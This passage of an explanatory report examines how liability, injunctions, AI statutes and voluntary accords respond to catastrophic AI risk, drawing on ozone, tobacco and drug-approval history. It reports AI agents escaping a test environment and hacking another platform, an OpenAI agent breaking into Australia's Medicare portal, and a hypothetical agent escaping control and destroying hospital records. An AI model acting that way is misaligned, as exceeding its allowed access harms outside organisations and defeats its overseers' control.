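1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If regulators succeed 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in ten cases is still almost 10%. A society can accept that risk with aerosol sprays or financial swaps, because it can repair some of the damage and regulate better next time.

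The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that there are ten such dangers and that regulators are no better at stopping them than at stopping ordinary ones. Regulators may be better at it, because people take frightening risks more seriously, as with nuclear power. But many effective rules follow a first accident, and here the first accident could kill everyone, so regulators may also be worse at it. The historical record can't settle this, because it can't include a failure that killed everyone.

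A less likely harm can justify action if it is more severe, as the court in the leaded petrol case reasoned. The case for acting early is also stronger when the action is easy to reverse, as the pause in recombinant DNA research was.

Even the success on ozone depended partly on luck. The chemical industry had chosen the chlorine compounds known as CFCs for reasons that had nothing to do with ozone. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if the industry had developed bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole could have appeared everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, when nobody would have been prepared for it.

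## Can courts prevent a catastrophe?

A company may take care even when no regulator is watching it, because the people it harms can sue. Liability can therefore prevent harm, even though courts usually hear a case only after someone has been hurt.

### How liability works in advance

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell has developed much of the theory. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution justified if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In symbols, a precaution is worth taking if

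B < (p₀ − p₁) × D.

B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ is the chance of an accident without it, p₁ is the chance with it, and D is the damage an accident would do. Suppose a $1 million valve cuts the chance of a $200 million explosion from 3% to 1%. The valve prevents $4 million of expected damage, so a factory owner who would have to pay for the explosion will buy it, even if no judge or inspector has considered whether the factory needs one.

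This works only if the owner can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when a company's assets, A, are smaller than the damage. The company can't lose more than it owns, so it takes the precaution only if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × A.

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets. For $500 million, it could cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. That would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, 20 times the cost. But the developer would save only 1% of its $10 billion in assets, or $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend the money.

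These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution would free the developer from the whole 2% chance of losing $10 billion. Avoiding that risk is worth $200 million to the developer, which is a better incentive but still too weak.

Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, so it could pay full damages for a much larger accident, but no company could cover the worst cases. Even at $1 million per life, the death of a tenth of humanity would be a loss of about $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

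Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found drawbacks to both. Either requirement can keep small companies out of worthwhile activities. Insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can see how careful each company is. Otherwise it makes them less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm.

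### Proof and delay

A plaintiff also has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. If a terrorist made a virus with a chatbot's help, the victims might have to show which chatbot it was and that the terrorist could not have made the virus using textbooks alone. The developer could blame the terrorist. OpenAI is using a similar defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

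Lawsuits can take decades to change an industry. In 1950, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the first lawsuit by a smoker followed in 1954. No jury awarded damages until 1988, and an appeals court overturned that award. In November 1998, the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

Asbestos victims won sooner but ran into the judgment-proof problem. Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, sued several manufacturers in 1969 and died before the trial. An appeals court upheld his victory in 1973, and thousands of other workers then sued. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust set up to pay its victims opened in 1988, soon ran short of money, and by 1995 was paying about ten cents on the dollar.

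These limits compound. The developer in the example would save $100 million by taking the $500 million precaution. If victims would win only half the time, it would save $50 million. If they would also have to wait 20 years for their money, that saving would be worth about $19 million today at 5% interest.

Human extinction would leave no plaintiffs and no courts, so the threat of being sued for it gives a developer no reason to be careful. The developer's staff would die too, which gives them a much stronger reason to be careful than any damages. But each of them weighs mainly their own life and their family's against the profits, and may believe a rival would take the same risk anyway.

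### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has the most developed plan for getting around this. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would make developers pay for that risk early, through punitive damages (money a court awards on top of compensation) in smaller cases.

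Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and destroys a hospital's records, doing $100 million of damage. The court finds that releasing the agent also created a 1 in 100,000 risk of a catastrophe, which the court values at $100 trillion, so the expected harm from that risk is $1 billion. If the agent had a 5% chance of causing a near miss like the one at the hospital, the court would set punitive damages at $20 billion, because a 5% chance of paying $20 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average. The prospect of these damages would give the developer a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe before release, even though nobody could sue over the catastrophe itself.

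The plan has two other parts, both listed in Harvard Law School's notice of a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The first is strict liability, which makes people pay for injuries they cause even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the law already applies this rule. The second is compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Premiums are due before any accident, so a developer would start paying for a risky model straight away.

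Part of the appeal is that judges could start without waiting for a legislature. They developed strict liability for dangerous activities case by case and could extend it to AI the same way. Compulsory insurance, though, would need a statute.

Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knows, because plaintiffs can demand its internal records. Suits by American states exposed millions of pages from the tobacco companies, including evidence that they had long known smoking was dangerous. Such disclosure could help with the information problem when a company holds the best evidence about its own product, as the makers of leaded petrol did. But a settlement can end a case before the public sees much.

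### Objections to Weil

The developer might prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, a filter that stopped agents from deleting files could spare the developer large punitive damages without making a more capable agent any easier to control. Weil concedes the problem in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that courts should award the highest damages for the kinds of accident that a developer can prevent only by also reducing the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but a court would need to understand AI failures very well to apply it. The plan also works only if near misses happen.

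Courts would have to quantify the risk of catastrophe too. At the end of the 2023 forecasting study, the median estimates of the skeptics and the concerned group still differed by a factor of more than 160, and juries' awards could differ just as widely.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be lawful, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation, and nearly all of it is for a risk to people outside the case. Weil acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages, so this part of his plan would probably need the Supreme Court to relax those limits.

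The developer in the example couldn't pay $20 billion, so a lot depends on the insurance. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry can cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Insurers might still cover near misses, but perhaps not if the punitive damages are this large.

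Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He has a good case for accidents that a company could survive and pay for, since the developer usually knows more about its model than any agency does. His critics have the better argument for the largest disasters, because a regulator can stop a release without waiting for a near miss.

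### The suits over users' deaths

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, that February. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of it go ahead under existing law. She treated the app as a product that could be defective, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

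In November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably deserve much of the credit, although senators were also investigating the company. In early 2026, it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Because it settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

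Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Its founders returned to Google in a 2024 deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). When it filed, the company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

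*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that will pay just over $32 million and keep the platform running. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. A judge still has to approve both sales. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with unsettled claims would then generally have to share the proceeds with the other creditors, and could not pursue the new owner. Garcia had also sued Google, which can afford to pay, but not every plaintiff will have a second defendant that can.

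OpenAI has far more money and faces many more suits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that one advocacy group, which had already helped file a dozen cases against the company, added four more on 14 October 2026. A California court is handling many of these cases together. One of the new cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another recent suit, in which parents say ChatGPT planned how their daughter should come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

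These are allegations, and on 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. If OpenAI settles, they may never get a general answer. Meta settled in October, midway through an addictive-design trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

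States are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Iowa's separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents is closer to catastrophic risk than the others, but it also followed an incident.

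In the cases over deaths, the courts acted after the harm. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to children 21 months after Setzer died. The change could still protect other children, because the harm came one user at a time. But if a first accident killed a large part of humanity, changes made afterwards would come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

### Stopping conduct before harm

A judge can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it, before anyone has been hurt. To get one before trial in an American federal court, a claimant has to show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the hardship to them outweighs the hardship to the other side, and that the order is in the public interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2008 when it lifted limits on the US Navy's use of sonar,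 which environmental groups said was injuring whales. It held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough.

Judges have occasionally stopped a new technology in time. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the first planned outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria, which scientists hoped would protect crops from frost. An appeals court upheld the order the next year because the National Institutes of Health had not properly studied the environmental risks. Outdoor tests of such bacteria went ahead in 1987 without known harm. The order was easy to reverse and delayed the tests by a few years at most. But the challengers won because a statute required the agency to study those risks before approving the release, and no federal agency has to approve a new AI model.

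Courts are less receptive when the danger is in dispute. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court also ruled against them, finding that they had shown no credible threat of harm and that the US government did not control the collider. Physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe, so the judges were right to refuse. But judges who are this cautious could also reject a correct warning that most experts had not yet accepted.

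The most direct attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe by injunction began on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits asked a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No court had ruled and no defendant had responded when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 13 November.

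The groups have better evidence than the collider's opponents had. They allege in their complaint that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also quote the developers' own leaders, whose warnings the companies can't easily dismiss as the fears of outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

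The companies do have other defences. The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, which private plaintiffs can use only if they have lost money or property themselves. They also have no statute like the one in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, where Congress had told the agency to act on danger. And an order against five American companies would not bind a developer in China.

California's test for a pretrial order is somewhat more flexible than the federal one, because a judge can accept a weaker legal case if the threatened harm is much greater. But the state also generally requires the claimants to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Freezing the work of five of the world's leading AI developers could cost billions of dollars, far more than four nonprofits could pay.

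## How fast is AI law moving compared with AI?

Most of the laws at issue in these suits are older than the technology involved. Since 2021, governments have also been writing rules specifically for AI. China's first rules for chatbots took effect within months of ChatGPT's release, while the European Union has delayed some of its AI rules until 2028.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Parliament and the member states' governments added that chapter during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law. The Act's slow passage gave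 legislators time to learn about these models. If the EU had passed it within 18 months, it would probably have missed the models that now matter most for catastrophic risk.

The EU published the final text of the AI Act in July 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025. Legal duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and those with the most capable models had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model escaping human control. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

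The rules for high-risk uses were due to follow in August 2026. Companies were waiting for official technical standards, because those that meet a standard can presume that they comply with the Act. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 and EU governments on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for uses such as hiring were due to start. Those rules now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical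 devices, start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the EU for postponing the Act's demands on high-risk systems while doing little to improve them. She thinks the Act demands too much of these systems. The delay didn't affect the duties on general-purpose models, but those have no official standards either. By October 2026 the Commission had not even asked for any and was pointing developers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

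### Federal orders and bills in the United States

On 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, under which wilfully ignoring such a demand can be a crime. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and three days later signed another that directed agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation.

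Collingridge's reasoning suggests that easily reversed rules are useful when a danger proves imaginary. But a new government can also reverse them before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Biden's executive order on AI, for example, lasted less than 15 months before his successor revoked it.

The administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that the 2025 budget bill originally included a ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. Trump later signed an executive order with the same aim.

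Congress has considered bills on frontier AI but has not passed one. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would create a federal testing programme. By June 2026 Congress was starting to debate a bipartisan bill on frontier models, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). A later Senate draft would let the government block some releases. In mid-September the safety bills still lacked the votes to advance.

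### Three state laws

The states have moved faster. California's governor vetoed a demanding safety bill in September 2024. In July 2025 its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, rewrote another bill, SB 53, as a milder bill on frontier models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), the law requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who expose dangers.

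SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* points out that the law also covers models that evade their developer's control. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a safety plan, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach, so a company that finds its plan inconvenient can weaken it, as long as it explains the change publicly.

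New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. The governor signed the bill in December after negotiating terms closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

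CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules, found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. This helps explain the states' speed, since companies have less reason to fight a law that mostly requires them to document their existing practice. Such a law also does less to change what companies do.

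The weaker laws are still useful. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 is meant to ease it by requiring companies to disclose evidence that could support stricter rules later. How well this works depends on whether legislators act on the evidence before the risks grow much larger.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary Joint Commitment, which Trump called "almost like a constitution". The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

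It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. By the end of December, each company is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

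This soft law was quick, with its first deadlines only 93 days after the signing, but it contains no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for breaking a public promise, as it did with Facebook, but a promise to "aim" at something is hard to break.

### China

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Companies must use lawfully obtained training data and keep banned political content out of their chatbots' answers. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The regulator can order a company to suspend its service, and older laws on data and cybersecurity allow fines.

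The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a developer that uses a model only inside its own laboratory. China still has no general AI law. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, according to the news site ifeng.

| Measure | Proposed | In effect | Binding? | Highest penalty |
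|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | Yes | Suspension of the service, plus fines under older laws |
| Biden's executive order | – | October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | $10,000 fine or a year in prison |
| EU bans on certain uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | Yes | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Added during negotiations | August 2025 | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover, from August 2026 |
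| EU rules on high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | July 2025 | January 2026 | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Joint Commitment | – | September 2026 | No | None |

For large companies, the EU's fine is the higher of the two amounts. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) confirms the 7% figure for banned uses. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $1.5 billion in the EU for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, but only $1 million per violation in California.

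### Two measures of AI progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend.

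The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, a more than 16-fold increase, or one doubling every three months. It can double only once more, because it can't exceed 100%. Over the same period, the failure rate fell by only about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%.

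Now compare the first index with New York's law. The RAISE Act will take effect 22 months after its sponsors introduced it. At 14 points a year, the best AI model should improve over that time by

14 × 22/12 ≈ 26 points.

This is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The EU's 16-month postponement of its rules on uses such as hiring equals about 19 points of AI progress, nearly all of that gap. SB 53 moved much faster, with about seven points of progress between its rewriting in July 2025 and its first day in force. But that figure understates California's delay, because the state had spent most of 2024 on the bill that its governor vetoed.

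The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act but before the Act began to apply.

A rule can remain useful even if AI improves while legislators are working on it. The duty to publish a safety plan applies as well to a model that scores 174 as to one that scores 150. A threshold based on training compute becomes outdated faster. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but as training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models with fewer.

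Neither index measures danger. A model's ability to design a virus could improve greatly with a gain of only a few points, or not at all with a gain of 26. The comparison therefore can't show whether the law came before models reached a dangerous level of ability. It does show that AI can change a lot during a two-year delay, whereas workplace machinery changed little while OSHA was writing its rule.

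### The Medicare breach

A government can respond to an incident only after someone notices it and tells the government. Both delays are known unusually precisely for a breach in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, after trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

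Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the last event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
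| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then sent its warning to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the weakness.

The process took 92 days, and the government received no notice for the first 83, so a faster government could have saved at most nine days. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or deleted anything, so the delay probably did little harm this time. But an agent that kept its access, or copied itself elsewhere, would have had almost three months to act.

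Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government about the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now plans an AI safety law for 2027. If parliament passes it by the middle of that year, it will come about 12 months after the breach. Parliament passed the minimum age for social media in only about a week, so it could act sooner if it wanted to.

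None of the laws in force clearly required a faster warning. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", about half the time OpenAI took to email Australia after recording the breach. But a breach that injured nobody probably doesn't meet the definition, and the report would have gone to California's emergency office rather than the Australian government. The deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so it wouldn't have applied during the first 54 days.

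### Has the law been quick?

AI law has moved quickly by historical standards. Leaded petrol was on sale in the United States for about 50 years before the first federal rule on its lead content, and Facebook was 14 years old when the EU's general data protection law took effect. China's rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties on general-purpose models followed 32 months after the release, and California's law 37 months after it.

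Existing law worked even faster when a regulator was willing to use it. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access within a month, on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

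The comparison makes governments look faster at controlling catastrophic risks than they are. Italy's order concerned privacy, and much of China's regulation concerns content, so neither is good evidence of how fast governments act on those risks. The EU's duties and SB 53 are better evidence, and they took about three years.

Counting from ChatGPT's release also starts too late, because people had warned about losing control of AI long before then. In 2015, thousands signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Counting from that letter, the EU's duties took ten years, which is slower than the response to CFCs or recombinant DNA. They took 26 months counting from May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Both counts end at the first binding rules, but the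 response lag hasn't ended, because agents were still breaking into outside systems in the summer of 2026.

AI law has moved quickly compared with earlier laws but slowly compared with AI, which is improving much faster than petrol additives did.

### Amodei's call to slow down

If law can't go much faster, another option is to slow AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved towards this view during 2026. In June he cited the Collingridge dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to explain why Anthropic had so far supported only transparency laws: in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation modelled on aviation, and worried that governments were at least a year behind.

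On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and having democracies agree on safety standards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He also thought a proper slowdown would probably need the cooperation of authoritarian countries.

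The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman backed a voluntary slowdown and that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation. Elon Musk also supported a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies consider the companies' fears overblown or self-serving. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies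 held accountable for what they build, but also thought it important to stay ahead.

The argument about China is strongest against a slowdown by one country. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most dangerous systems may still arrive, and the United States will have less influence over them. Amodei shares some of this worry and writes that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

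How much a country risks by slowing down depends on its lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals and slow to half the rivals' speed. The gap then shrinks by half a month every month, so the Americans stay ahead for a year. They would stay ahead longer if the rivals had been advancing partly by copying them. A country can therefore use its lead to make time for safety work, but doing so uses up the lead.

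The objection also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will control it. If nobody yet knows how to control such a system, building it first is no advantage, and both countries would be safer if both slowed down. People who are confident that developers will solve this problem along the way have good reason to fear a Chinese lead more than a fast race, but anyone who lacks that confidence has good reason to want an agreement.

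An agreement to slow AI down looks distant because each side treats the proposal as the other's trick. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the same proposal an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, argues that Amodei's essay is really about protecting the American lead. That reading has some basis in what Amodei says about authoritarian powers, but it makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

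The accord that Amodei and the other executives reached with Trump 17 days after the essay provided for auditors but not for a slower pace. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The same month, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which beat Epoch AI's trend, so eight weeks after the call the public frontier was still moving faster than before. This one release can't show whether Anthropic has slowed down, because the company may have trained much of the model before Amodei wrote the first essay, and he had warned that progress would still seem fast.

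## How does approval before sale work for medicines and aircraft?

In June, Amodei called for binding AI regulation modeled on aviation rules. Under approval before sale, an American company can't sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, or a new medicine until the FDA has approved it.

### The steps for a medicine

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and its plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to review them. The FDA can put a trial on hold if, for example, the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Human trials usually have three phases, and the FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures for them.

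| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and plan the larger trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and look for rarer side effects | 25% to 30% |

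On these figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The company then applies for approval and must submit all its studies. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the agency's specialists take 6 to 10 months to review them, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data. The FDA can approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more studies. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study, puts the earlier laboratory and animal work at three to six years and the human trials at six to seven, with some overlap.

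The FDA considers it "impossible" to know everything about a drug's safety at approval, so it continues monitoring after the drug goes on sale (FDA's *Step 5*). Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and the agency can add warnings or take stronger measures.

### Why the stages help

Drug trials reduce the information problem by giving a drug to progressively larger groups. Suppose a drug seriously injures one user in 50. If 80 people take it in phase 1, there is an 80% chance that it injures at least one of them, and the average number injured is 1.6. If the company sold it to a million people without a trial, it would injure about 20,000.

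Animal tests can't replace the small first trial in humans. MedCity News' *FDA Phase Out of Animal Test Requirements for Drugs Begins With Biologics* (2025) describes an antibody that had seemed harmless in monkeys but caused life-threatening reactions in its first human trial. All six men who received the drug in the trial, held in London in 2006, had these reactions. Doctors had dosed them minutes apart, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. A small trial limits harm best when researchers wait for the result of each step before taking the next.

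Approval before sale also makes entrenchment less of a problem. A company that fails to win approval loses what it has spent, but no patients have come to rely on the drug.

The rule also changes who benefits from delay. While scientists argued about leaded petrol, Ethyl kept selling it. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until it has satisfied the FDA, so it has a strong reason to produce the evidence quickly. Yandell Henderson had asked for something close to this rule at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol. The United States adopted it for drugs 13 years later, after a mass poisoning.

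### The raspberry-flavoured medicine

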